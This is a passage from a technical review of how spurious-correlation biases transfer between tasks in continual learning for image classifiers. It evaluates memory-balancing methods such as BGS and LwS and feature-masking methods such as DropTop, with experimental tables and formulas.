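Methods that protect old knowledge restrict this correction. Lee and colleagues tested three such methods that have no memory of old images:

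- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Learning without forgetting (LWF) uses distillation on the new images instead of stored ones.
- PackNet reserves a separate part of the network for each task, though later tasks can still use the earlier parts.

For these methods and for ER, the gap in BMR or DCA between the biased and unbiased runs was larger than for fine-tuning. It mostly grew as the balance shifted towards stability. Accuracy on the second task was similar in both runs on Split CIFAR-100S and Split ImageNet-100C, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the gap. On the face images, accuracy also differed, though by less than DCA.

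On Split CIFAR-100S, the same trend appeared even when the first task was biased only at level 2, where about 63% of the images follow the pattern. The gap was larger when the second task also had a colour bias, probably because a network that already responds to colour learns a new colour rule more easily.

### Backward transfer

To test backward transfer, Lee and colleagues kept the first task unbiased, varied the bias of the second, and measured bias on the first after training on both. The trend reversed, with fine-tuning showing the largest gap and the other methods showing a larger gap as the balance shifted towards plasticity. PackNet can't transfer bias backward because its predictions for old tasks never change.

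Bias transfer is therefore hard to avoid by adjusting a method's settings, because protecting old tasks more strongly preserves their biases, while protecting them less lets the biases of new tasks affect them.

### A check on the network's features

BMR measures only changes in the final answer. To see whether the bias also reaches the features beneath the output layer, Lee and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of features for the same images. Let each row of $X$ hold the features of one test image in colour, and let the same row of $Y$ hold the features of its greyscale twin, with the average of each column subtracted. The linear version of CKA is

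$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if the two sets of features are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and it is lower the more they differ. A network that ignored colour would score close to 1.

They computed CKA on the second task for networks trained with EWC. It fell as the first task became more biased and as EWC protected old weights more strongly. For backward transfer, they computed CKA on the first task, and it fell as the second task became more biased and as EWC protected old weights less strongly. Both results match the pattern in BMR, so the transfer isn't confined to the output layer. However, a low CKA does not show that the network uses colour to choose its answer, and they report this check only for EWC on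 Split CIFAR-100S.

### Longer sequences

Bias can last through many unbiased tasks. Lee and colleagues biased only the first of ten Split CIFAR-100S tasks and measured BMR on the tenth. BMR there was mostly higher than when all ten tasks were unbiased, with the largest gap in the most stable settings. When only the tenth task was biased, BMR on the first task also mostly rose, with the largest increase in the most plastic settings. Both experiments included ER, EWC and LWF, and the first also included PackNet.

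One experiment tested whether bias accumulates across five tasks by setting zero to four of the first four to bias level 4. The more tasks were biased, the higher the BMR on the unbiased fifth task. In a second experiment, BMR on the first task likewise rose with the number of biased later tasks. Both experiments used only LWF, which stores no images.

Another experiment combined two biases, using three tasks from a version of the celebrity data split into eight. In the first task age was linked to gender, in the second age was linked to smiling, and the third had neither link. For ER, EWC and LWF, DCA on the third task was mostly higher for both gender and smiling than when all three tasks were unbiased. The appendix contains a matching backward experiment, also with ER.

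Lee and colleagues also call this accumulation, but it shows only that a model can carry two biases forward at once. They switched both biases on or off together, so the comparison cannot show whether one made the other worse.

### The evidence for replay

| Experiment | Setting | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, two tasks | Task-incremental | ER | Fine-tuning, EWC, LWF, PackNet |
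| Gender, two tasks | Domain-incremental | ER | Fine-tuning, EWC, LWF |
| Noise, two tasks | Class-incremental | ER, iCaRL, EEIL, LWF with ER | Fine-tuning |
| Colour, ten tasks | Task-incremental | ER | EWC, LWF, PackNet |
| Same bias in several tasks | Task-incremental | none | LWF |
| Gender and smiling, three tasks | Domain-incremental | ER | EWC, LWF |

The class-incremental row is the closest to online class-incremental learning. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have the nearest average features, and EEIL combines replay with distillation. The paper, including its appendices, has no replay experiment on whether the same bias builds up over several tasks.

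Memory size affects stability, but it also determines how many first-task images the network can train on again during the second task. At the most stable setting in the two-task experiments, ER stores and replays all of them. Forward transfer at this setting therefore shows the effect of training on a biased and an unbiased task together, and is not evidence that a small memory amplifies the bias.

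The most detailed replay figures come from an earlier version of the work, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), which used watermarks instead of noise. Many of ImageNet's carton photographs carry a watermark, and networks trained on ImageNet tend to label any watermarked picture as a carton. Lee, Jung and Moon trained ER on two class-incremental tasks, with or without the carton class in one of them. They then added watermarks to test images from the other task and recorded which wrong answers replaced the correct ones. The replay memory held all of the first task's images in the forward test and 10% of them in the backward test.

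| New answer after adding a watermark | Forward, carton in task 1 | Forward, no carton | Backward, carton in task 2 | Backward, no carton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | 4.0% | – | 5.7% | – |
| Another class from task 1 | 4.5% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Another class from task 2 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| Total (BMR) | 16.3% | 13.8% | 29.4% | 29.4% |

In the forward test, the carton class raised BMR by 2.5 points. The link between watermarks and cartons is clearer in the individual answers. The model answered "carton" for 4.0% of the images and chose each of the other nine first-task classes for about 0.5%.

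In the backward test, the network's answer changed to "carton" for 5.7% of the images, compared with an average of 2.4% for each of the other nine new classes. This suggests that bias did transfer, although BMR was the same with and without the carton class. Lee and colleagues attribute the equal BMR to recency bias. A watermark makes an old image harder to recognise, and the network then tends to predict one of the newest classes, whether or not cartons are among them. Total BMR can therefore miss transfer in class-incremental learning, so it is worth counting how many answers change to the class linked with the cue.

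A larger memory doesn't always leave a model more biased. In ten-task runs on Split ImageNet-100C where every task was biased to some degree, doubling ER's memory from 1,000 to 2,000 images lowered average BMR from 36.5% to 28.9% and raised accuracy from 23.5% to 31.9%. Some of the drop in BMR may have occurred because the better-trained network was less sensitive to noise.

### When replay should cancel a bias

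Replay should help most when two tasks have opposite biases, because mixing their images removes the correlation. Lee and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the published paper. In the first face task, gender and age were linked one way in 99% of the images, and in the second task they were linked the opposite way in 99%. ER stored all of the first task's images.

When the two tasks were otherwise alike, the biases nearly cancelled, with a DCA of 3.5% on the first task and 3.2% on the second. When the first task had closed mouths and the second slightly open ones, DCA was 63.2% and 44.5%. The network could apparently use the mouth to tell which task a face came from and then apply that task's gender rule. As a result, it was only about 65% accurate on the first task and 67% on the second when tested on faces with equal numbers of each gender and age group.

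The result limits Lesort's case for replay as a solution to local spurious features. It may also matter for class-incremental learning, where tasks contain different classes and so usually look different. A network that can tell vehicles from animals could learn that sky indicates one class among the vehicles and another among the animals, and keep both rules despite replay.

### Related experiments and replications

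The order of tasks can harm learning even when the learner keeps all its data. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) generated images of simple objects for three domain-incremental tasks. In every task, the correct answer is "yes" if the image contains a sphere and a small cube. Each task also has its own shortcut, which is the presence of a blue, a metal or a large object.

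Write $g$ for the true rule and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for the shortcuts. In the stricter version of the dataset, the shortcut of one task can appear in images of another task whatever the answer. Any rule $r$ that is right on every possible image of all three tasks must satisfy

$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". No combination of shortcuts alone meets this condition, so the three tasks together favour the true rule.

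A network trained on all three tasks at once scored 95.7% on test images without shortcuts. A network that learned the tasks in turn, but kept training on all the data so far, scored 72.6%. ER with 100 stored images scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Lost data cannot explain the 23-point drop from 95.7% to 72.6%. Old shortcuts may not explain all of it either, because the network trained in sequence was also less accurate on the tasks' own test images, scoring 86% to 91%, compared with 98% to 99% for the network trained on all tasks at once.

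In an easier version of the dataset, each shortcut appears only in its own task, so the rule "blue, metal or large" is enough to answer everything correctly. ER almost completely prevented forgetting across the three tasks, but this didn't help on images without shortcuts, where it scored 50.1%, because the network had learned the shortcuts. Training on all three tasks at once did no better, at 50.0%.

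No direct replication of Lee and colleagues' experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reuses Split ImageNet-100C to compare remedies, but it reports accuracy on it, not BMR, and does not vary the bias of a single task. *ErrorEraser* (2025) has a design similar to Lee and colleagues', but the first task contains wrong labels rather than a spurious correlation, and the later data are clean. It reports that the wrong labels impair learning on later tasks, including with the replay method DER++.

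Gu and Shi (2025) asked whether earlier training makes a network more likely to adopt a new shortcut in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*. Their networks first learned eight groups of CIFAR-100 classes without a planted cue, then four more groups, two of which had a magenta patch on every image. For a network trained only on the last four groups, covering the patch lowered accuracy on the marked groups from 62.8% to 60.8%. For DER++, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 67.6%, and fine-tuning and EWC showed similar gains.

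So the continual learners did not rely on the patch more than the network trained from scratch did. But it is hard to see why the patch should have hurt them, since it correctly narrowed the answer to two groups. The first phase also had no cue, so there was no bias to transfer.

### From many epochs to a single pass

Greyscale and added noise are artificial cues that affect the whole image, unlike a patch of sky behind an airplane. Lee and colleagues also found that bias transferred in both directions with more natural attributes, in two domain-incremental experiments. One linked the type of site in satellite images to the continent, and the other linked contradictions between sentences to words such as "never".

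The class-incremental evidence is weakest for the least and most stable methods. Fine-tuning forgot the first task entirely, which left its backward BMR undefined, and Lee and colleagues excluded a frozen network because it gave misleading stability scores. A replay method with a small memory has a milder form of fine-tuning's problem, because its BMR on an old task depends on the few images it still classifies correctly, which may be unusually easy.

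None of these experiments trained in a single pass over the data. An online learner with a small memory forgets much of what it learned, which would put it towards the plastic end of the scale. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that backward transfer of bias is the greater risk there. However, one pass over a new task may be too short for the network to learn that task's bias fully. An online test would have to record the wrong class given in each changed answer, because forgetting and recency bias would distort the overall BMR.

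## Can the memory be balanced against spurious correlations?

A learner cannot avoid bias transfer by protecting old tasks more or less strongly, so several methods change what the memory holds. In the running example, a random memory of 500 images ends the stream with about 50 airplanes, only two or three of them parked on grass. A balanced memory would hold as many airplanes on grass as in the sky, so the background would no longer predict the class among the stored images. The learner can fill such a memory directly if every image has a background label. Otherwise, it has to estimate which images are exceptions, and the best-tested signal for this is the training loss.

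### Balancing with attribute labels

After their experiments on bias transfer, Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy, group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS), which builds on two earlier methods. GDumb stores equal numbers of images from every class and trains a new network on those images alone when it has to make predictions. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) starts from a network trained on biased data and retrains only the last layer, using validation images in which every combination of class and attribute is equally common.

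BGS divides the memory into cells, one for each combination of class and attribute. With $K$ slots, $C$ classes so far and $A$ attribute values, each cell may hold up to

$$k = \frac{K}{C \times A}$$

images. The learner stores a new image if its cell holds fewer than $k$. When the memory is full, it makes room by removing an image from the largest cell. Meanwhile the network trains with any continual learning method, and BGS then retrains the last layer on the balanced memory.

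With 500 slots, each of the four cells in the first task gets 125 images, and the task's 250 parked airplanes are enough to fill their cell. By the end of the stream, the memory is divided into 20 cells of 25 images. It then holds 25 parked airplanes, about ten times as many as a random memory would, and 25 airplanes in the sky, about half as many as a random memory would. The sampling rule uses each image only once and keeps a count for each cell, so it would also work in a single pass.

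The table shows Lee and colleagues' class-incremental results on Split ImageNet-100C, the benchmark with added noise, for 2,000 slots and 70 epochs per task.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | BMR | BMR with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 31.89% | 33.43% | 28.93% | 21.83% |
| iCaRL | 36.79% | 41.77% | 34.55% | 12.92% |
| EEIL | 46.45% | 43.03% | 26.49% | 17.53% |
| DER | 47.20% | 45.62% | 31.90% | 19.33% |

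BMR fell for every method, but the two most accurate methods lost some accuracy, possibly because BGS fills ten of each class's 20 slots with noisy images. But on the class-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100S, where the bias is in colour, BGS raised EEIL's accuracy from 27.4% to 33.0% and DER's from 29.2% to 34.4%, again with 2,000 slots.

BMR dropped most for iCaRL, but this result does not test last-layer retraining. iCaRL classifies images by their distance to each class's average features, so Lee and colleagues retrained its whole network on the balanced memory. They warn that BGS may leave the features biased if only the last layer is retrained, and the size of iCaRL's drop is consistent with that warning. However, iCaRL also computes its class averages from the memory, so balancing the memory changes its decisions even before any retraining.

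For the replay methods, BGS changes both the replayed images and the final training of the last layer, so these results cannot show which change helped more. Retraining on equal numbers of images per class should also reduce recency bias, which may explain part of the accuracy gain.

The stored images seem to be necessary. In the task-incremental colour experiment, Lee and colleagues also tried retraining the last layer after each task on a fifth of that task's own data. This gave a BMR of 55.0%, compared with 52.9% for plain fine-tuning. The same researchers had warned in *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) that applying ordinary debiasing methods after each step can cause significant forgetting.

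BGS had a much smaller effect in an eight-task domain-incremental test on celebrity photographs with their natural gender bias. With 160 memory slots, ER's DCA went from 27.1% to 26.4% with BGS, a difference well within the variation between runs. The memory held only about five images for each combination of task, class and gender.

The main obstacle to balancing the memory is the need to label every image for the right attribute. Balancing across several attributes also divides the memory into very small cells. Ten classes and three yes-or-no attributes make 80 cells, so a memory of 500 images holds about six per cell. If every airplane in the stream is in the sky, the cell for parked airplanes stays empty.

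Replay adds another problem, because BGS retrains the last layer on the same images that the network has been replaying, whereas DFR uses validation images. If the network has memorised its 25 parked airplanes, the last layer already classifies them correctly, and retraining will change it little. The learner could keep some memory slots out of replay and use them only for the final retraining, but that would leave fewer images to protect against forgetting.

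### Loss as a stand-in for the label

Capitani and colleagues propose Learning without Shortcuts (LwS), a method that needs no attribute labels. At the start of each task, a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet computes features for the task's whole training set. The k-means algorithm, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, then splits each class into eight clusters. In a task about necklaces, the clusters might separate women with a necklace from men with one, but they might also reflect pose or lighting.

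LwS then trains the network to predict both the class and the cluster of each image. For an image in cluster $c$, the loss is

$$L = w_c L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{cluster}}, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L_{\text{class}} + \gamma L_{\text{cluster}}\big],$$

where $N_c$ is the number of images in the cluster, $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over them, and $\gamma$ sets how much errors about the cluster count. Suppose that one cluster held the airplanes in the sky, with an average class loss of 0.05, and another the parked ones, with 3.0. Counting only the class loss, the second average is 60 times the first. Dividing by cluster size would multiply the ratio by another 19. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this second factor and uses only a running average of the loss, so it is unclear how strongly LwS favours small clusters.

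LwS does not use the clusters to choose which images to store in memory. In task $t$, it reserves $M/t$ of the memory's $M$ slots for the new task. After five epochs, it computes the class loss of every training image in the task. It divides the range from the lowest to the highest loss into bins of equal width and gives each bin the same number of slots. As training continues, it stores an image if the image's bin still has room.

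For the first task of the running example, a memory of 500 with four bins would have 125 slots per bin. Suppose the network relies on the background and its losses run from 0 to 4:

| Loss | Images in the task | Exceptions among them | Images stored | Exceptions stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 9,300 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 300 | 300 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 to 4 | 200 | 200 | 125 | 125 |

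Half of the stored images are exceptions, compared with about 5% in a random memory.

Bins of equal width are vulnerable to outliers. If one mislabelled image had a loss of 16, each bin would be four units wide, and almost all the other images would fall into the lowest one. Only 125 images from that bin would be stored, about six of them exceptions, and most of the memory would stay empty.

When LwS replays a stored image, it trains on the correct class and cluster and penalizes changes in the image's cluster scores. The penalty is $\lVert \bar h - h' \rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ are the scores saved with the image and $h'$ are the current ones. Saving cluster scores avoids the risk in DER++ of preserving a wrong class score. But if the clusters follow the background, the penalty encourages the network to keep representing the background.

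### How much the memory rule contributes

Capitani and colleagues ran LwS with two memories, one filled by reservoir sampling and the other by loss, and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows worst-group accuracy on their face and tissue benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Slots | Reservoir | Loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, first set | 256 | 14.14% | 36.29% |
| Faces, first set | 512 | 18.50% | 52.12% |
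| Faces, first set | 1,024 | 17.87% | 56.98% |
| Faces, second set | 256 | 18.71% | 51.62% |
| Faces, second set | 512 | 19.37% | 48.50% |
| Faces, second set | 1,024 | 20.50% | 53.37% |
| Tissue | 256 | 41.40% | 79.40% |
| Tissue | 512 | 36.80% | 79.60% |
| Tissue | 1,024 | 55.80% | 80.40% |

This is the strongest evidence that the choice of stored images matters for spurious correlations. On the first set of faces, choosing 256 images by loss gave twice the worst-group accuracy of choosing 1,024 at random. Average accuracy also rose in every comparison. In at least one, on the second set of faces with 512 slots, the other three groups together lost about one point, because the worst group gained 29 points but the average over the four groups rose by only 7.

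The scores for the faces are still low. Every task is a yes-or-no question, so guessing would give each group 50%. A score of 18% for the worst group is far below that, as one would expect if the model answers by gender. With the loss-based memory and 1,024 slots, LwS is a few points better than guessing.

The other parts of LwS contribute much less. With a random memory and all its other parts, LwS does about as well on the faces as DER++, the best of the ordinary replay methods. With the loss-based memory, setting all the weights $w_c$ to 1 lowered worst-group accuracy on the first set of faces from 58.8% to 52.8%, and removing distillation lowered it from 61.6% to 58.8%. The starting figures differ because the paper's tables give different results for LwS (57.0%, 58.8% and 61.6%), so a gap of two or three points means little.

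LwS may succeed because it stores both easy and hard images. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that, for very small subsets, keeping only the hardest images was worse than choosing at random, and the 256 slots in the face experiments hold only 0.7% of the training images. LwS does not need many bins. Worst-group accuracy on the two sets of faces was 58.2% and 55.1% with two bins, 61.6% and 53.4% with four, and 50.4% and 51.0% with 32.

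### Comparison with BGS and with deliberate forgetting

Capitani and colleagues also compared LwS with BGS and with a method that tries to forget spurious correlations, from *Learning without Prejudices* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023). *Learning without Prejudices* distinguishes malignant forgetting, which harms the model, from benign forgetting, which helps when the training data are biased. The method tries to prevent malignant forgetting by generating features that imitate those of earlier tasks. It tries to encourage benign forgetting by combining contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar features, with changes to the features themselves. The paper reports good results on biased data, but only for domain-incremental learning, as Lee and colleagues note.

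Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. All four methods used a pretrained network, and the three that store images had 1,024 slots.

| Method | Faces, first set | Faces, second set | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 21.8% / 61.3% | 18.0% / 60.9% | 53.4% / 82.6% |
| Learning without Prejudices | 19.4% / 62.3% | 13.4% / 57.5% | 54.4% / 86.4% |
| BGS, with attribute labels | 55.7% / 74.6% | 56.6% / 76.5% | 77.6% / 91.9% |
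| LwS | 58.8% / 71.4% | 50.9% / 70.7% | 80.4% / 92.5% |

Learning without Prejudices did not improve on DER++ for the faces. Capitani and colleagues attribute its limited effect to the difficulty of training a generative model on a changing stream.

The paper calls BGS an upper bound because it uses the attribute labels, yet LwS had higher worst-group accuracy on the first set of faces and on tissue. LwS led by about three points in each case, but results varied by almost as much across the three runs. On the second set of faces, BGS had nearly six points higher worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was higher on both sets of faces.

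BGS is not a true upper bound for LwS, because LwS also changes how the whole network trains. A version of LwS that balanced its memory with real attribute labels would be a better one, and would show how much the loss-based guess reduces accuracy. Even so, LwS came notably close to BGS without the attribute labels that BGS used.

The results also depend on the pretrained network. Capitani and colleagues repeated the face experiments with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. LwS's worst-group accuracy on the second set fell from 50.9% to 36.0% with ordinary supervised pretraining and to 32.8% with MoCo v3, which learns without labels. LwS still outperformed DER++, which scored 18.0% or less on that set with either network. The paper does not test learners trained from scratch, which start without pretrained features.

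### From 25 epochs to a single pass

With its 25 epochs per task and separate outputs, LwS would need several changes to work in an online class-incremental stream.

Clustering needs all of a task's images before training begins. An online learner could instead collect a sample of new images in a temporary pool, cluster those, and assign later images to the nearest cluster. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pool in online learning but does not cluster it. It fills the pool by reservoir sampling during the task, then chooses the next memory from the pool and the old memory together. The pool also takes up storage, so a fair comparison would give plain ER the same number of extra slots.

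The loss ranking is harder to replace. LwS trains on the images for five epochs before it ranks them, then stores them when they appear again. In a single pass, the learner would have to measure each image's loss when it arrives and immediately decide whether to store it. This can work only after the network has learned the shortcut. If that takes the first 200 of the task's 1,000 steps, the remaining 8,000 images include about 400 exceptions, more than enough to fill half of a 500-slot memory. But if the network has barely learned the task by the end of the pass, as in Kim and colleagues' background experiment, the losses will be too similar for the learner to identify the exceptions.

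The highest and lowest losses are also unknown in advance. The learner could instead use a threshold based on recent images to divide images into high-loss and low-loss groups. LwS did about as well with two bins as with four, so this simplification might do little harm.

A shared classifier complicates this further, because an image's loss then also depends on the old classes. At the start of the second task with replay, stored airplanes greatly outnumber new birds, so a network that uses only the background gives a bird in the sky a probability of about 13% of being a bird, which is a loss of 2.1. By the end of the task, the probability is 54% and the loss is 0.6. For a bird on grass, the loss falls from 5.0 to 3.6. A loss threshold of 2 would therefore count even the ordinary birds in the sky as exceptions at first, and would separate them correctly only later.

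The gap between the two kinds of bird stays at 2.9 throughout, so the learner could compare each bird with other recent birds. It could also compute the loss over the scores for bird and deer alone, which gives about 0.05 and 3.0 for the two kinds at any point in the task. This does not require a task label at test time, because the new classes only need to be identified during training. The learner could then use this within-task loss to select examples for the memory, while training the network on the loss over all classes.

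Neither change would distinguish exceptions from mislabelled images, which also have high losses. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of deciding which stored images need more replay. It treats a rise in one image's loss as weak evidence unless the losses of similar images rise too. Applied to storage, this idea could favour a group of parked airplanes over an isolated mislabelled photograph. This would require features that place parked airplanes close together, and a memory with only two or three of them would provide few neighbours to check.

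### Selection rules that ignore the loss

Newer selection rules aim to cover the variety within each class. Shanbhag and colleagues give each class about the same number of slots and compare images by the features of a frozen pretrained network. For a class with $N$ candidates, they look for a set $S$ that makes the following sum large:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S}\big[s_j\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big].$$

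Here $\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)$ is the similarity between the features of two images, and the score $s_j$ is lower for images that are isolated or in a very crowded region. The sum is large when every candidate resembles some stored image. Once the memory covers airplanes in the sky well, adding another brings little benefit, and a parked airplane becomes a better choice. However, parked airplanes are rare, so they may count as isolated and get a lower score.

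On a 20-task version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, CARES reached 54.9% accuracy with 100 memory slots, compared with 44.7% for choosing the stored examples uniformly at random. That test was online but task-incremental. The learner can use class labels to reserve slots for rare classes, but it has no labels for rare groups within a class, such as parked airplanes.

Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, select images using two sets of features. One comes from the classifier and the other from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without class labels. In one version of their method, a stored image covers all images of its class within a certain distance. The learner chooses the set $L$ that covers the most images across the feature sets $m$, with weights $\alpha_m$:

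$$F(L) = \sum_m \alpha_m \Big|\bigcup_{x \in L} B^{(m)}(x)\Big|,$$

where $B^{(m)}(x)$ is the set of images that $x$ covers.

The second set of features could help against shortcuts. Yanowsky and Weinshall argue that a classifier compresses differences that don't matter for the current classes, while self-supervised features keep more of them. A classifier that has learned only the background may place parked airplanes near cats in feature space, but a self-supervised network might still represent the airplanes' wings. The learner could then detect that the parked airplanes differ from other airplane images in more than one way.

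With very few slots, though, a rule that picks images to cover the most others favours the majority. If airplanes get one slot and the features follow the background, the rule would always store an airplane in the sky, while random selection would store a parked one 5% of the time.

Their theory also has a different aim from balancing. It bounds the gap between a classifier's error on the training distribution, $R_{\text{train}}$, and on the test distribution, $R_{\text{test}}$, when only one class has a distorted memory:

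$$|R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}| \le \pi\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{test}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{train}})}.$$

The share of that class is $\pi$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its stored distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ is from its test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$. The bound favours a memory that reproduces the class faithfully, including its correlation with the background. If test airplanes follow the 95-to-5 mix and the memory is split evenly between backgrounds, the divergence in backgrounds alone is 0.49. With ten equal classes, the bound allows a gap of about five percentage points. That is a limit, not a predicted loss, but it shows why a rule designed for average accuracy gives no reason to store extra exceptions.

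Neither paper reports a test with a planted spurious attribute. Shanbhag and colleagues varied class sizes and label errors, while Yanowsky and Weinshall trained for 100 epochs on the ordinary versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their accuracy figures therefore do not show whether the selected memories weaken a shortcut or preserve it.

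## Can better features be learned while the stream passes?

Balancing the memory changes which images the network trains on. Other methods leave the memory alone and try to change what the network learns from each image. Two of them, OnPro (Wei et al., 2023) and DropTop (Kim et al., released later in 2023 and presented at AAAI 2024), target shortcuts in a single-pass stream. DropTop hides the features the network responds to most strongly, while OnPro adds training objectives meant to capture each class more fully. OnPro builds on OCM, a 2022 method with a more general argument for learning many features at once.

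### Hiding the most active features

DropTop can be added to any replay method. It relies on Kim and colleagues' assumption that shortcuts produce the network's strongest responses. If training hides the places where these responses occur, the network has to find other features.

The first layer turns an image into a grid of positions, with several numbers (channels) at each position. The last layer produces a coarser grid. DropTop enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the fine one, multiplies the two and averages over the channels:

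$$F_{\text{fuse}} = F_{\text{first}} \odot \text{Upsample}(F_{\text{last}}), \qquad A = \text{ChannelPool}(F_{\text{fuse}}).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A position scores highest in $A$ when both layers respond strongly there. DropTop then sets the top $\kappa$ percent of positions to zero in the first layer's output:

$$\tilde F_{\text{first}} = M \odot F_{\text{first}},$$

where the mask $M$ is 0 at the hidden positions and 1 everywhere else. All later layers work from the masked grid. At test time there is no mask.

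The right share to hide is unknown, so DropTop adjusts $\kappa$ separately for each class during training. It alternates between a slightly lower share, $\kappa\alpha$, and a slightly higher one, $\kappa/\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.9$. It uses each share for three steps at a time, then measures how much the loss on the stored images of that class has fallen. Once it has ten measurements for each share, it uses a t-test to check whether one share lowered the loss significantly more than the other. If so, that share becomes the new $\kappa$. Otherwise, $\kappa$ stays the same.

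One decision therefore takes 60 steps. With Kim and colleagues' batches of 32 new images, a Split CIFAR-10 task lasts about 312 steps, which allows five decisions per class.

DropTop always hides 5% of the positions to keep training stable. If $\kappa$ is below 5%, random positions make up the difference. For ER, DER++ and MIR, $\kappa$ starts at its ceiling of 5%, so it can't rise at first. For GSS and ASER, it starts at 0.5%, so nine-tenths of the hidden positions are random. Even if all five decisions in a task raised $\kappa$, it would reach only 0.85%.

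### What DropTop gains

Kim and colleagues report that DropTop raises average accuracy by up to 10.4%. That figure is the relative gain for MIR on isolated objects, where accuracy rose from 32.1% to 35.4%, or 3.3 percentage points. The largest gain in percentage points was 5.6, for ER on Split CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the five replay methods, all trained from scratch in a single pass.

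| Test images | Untreated | With DropTop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 24.8% | 26.2% | 1.4 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 55.1% | 2.5 |
| Split ImageNet-9, original | 41.9% | 43.8% | 1.9 |
| Split ImageNet-9, object only | 32.6% | 34.7% | 2.1 |
| Split ImageNet-9, repainted | 36.0% | 37.7% | 1.7 |

The last three rows give results for the same networks on different versions of the photographs. In points, DropTop's gains are about the same with and without backgrounds. Kim and colleagues say that the improvement is more noticeable on the edited images, but this is true mainly of the relative gains, because accuracy on those images starts lower. Removing the background lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points for the untreated networks and 9.1 for the DropTop networks. If DropTop had made the networks much less dependent on backgrounds, that drop should have shrunk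 more.

Hiding parts of an image at random is a common way to prevent overfitting, so some of the gain might be unrelated to shortcuts. Kim and colleagues tested this with three altered versions of DropTop. The next table gives averages over the five methods and over either the three ordinary benchmarks or the two edited ones. The untreated row comes from their main results.

| Version | Ordinary images | Edited images |
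|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| Random positions | 39.9% | 33.6% |
| Most active in the last layer only | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| Most active in both layers, without adjustment | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| Full DropTop | 41.7% | 36.4% |

On average, hiding random positions did not change accuracy on ordinary images and slightly lowered it on edited ones, so the choice of positions matters. The exception was ER, where random hiding raised accuracy on ordinary images from 42.3% to 43.9%, halfway to DropTop's 45.5%.

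Adjusting the share brings a smaller and less certain benefit. On the edited images, the version with a fixed share did better than full DropTop for DER++ and MIR. Its average over all five methods was lower because of GSS, where it scored 32.4% against full DropTop's 36.2%. Over the other four, it averaged 36.7% against 36.4%.

### Are the most active features shortcuts?

The ablation shows that hiding active positions helps, but it does not show that those positions contain shortcuts. Hiding the positions with strong responses in the last layer did not help without the first layer, though it should have if those responses marked the shortcuts. Kim and colleagues explain that the last layer lacks fine detail, such as object boundaries, so the first layer is needed to locate the shortcut precisely.

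Another possible explanation is that DropTop hides parts of the object. Early layers often respond strongly to edges and contrast, and in a photograph of an airplane against a clear sky, most of the edges belong to the airplane. DropTop might then hide the tail or the tip of a wing and leave the sky visible. This could also raise accuracy, because the network would have to learn more parts of the airplane.

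The mask is also small, hiding only 5% of all positions. If the sky fills half of the picture, at least 90% of the sky stays visible. A larger mask would not help, because accuracy began to fall when the mask hid more than 7.5% of positions, and the benefit was gone at 17.5%. DropTop is better suited to hiding small local cues, such as part of a leopard's face, than a background.

Another weakness of the rule for adjusting $\kappa$ is that it relies on the loss on stored images. Hiding the sky removes a cue that is right for nearly all the airplanes stored in the first task, so their loss should fall more slowly. The rule would then favour hiding less, which protects the shortcut. Once birds arrive, the sky no longer separates all the stored classes, and hiding it slows learning less. The rule may therefore work against the sky as a local spurious feature, but it is poorly suited to a correlation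 that the memory has inherited. Images that the network has memorised provide little signal either way because their loss is already close to zero.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether trying both shares on one network blurs the comparison. They trained two networks side by side, one for each direction, and 82.1% of the adjustments matched those of the single network. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61.5% with two networks and 61.0% with one. This supports using a single network, but both versions measured their loss on the same kind of memory.

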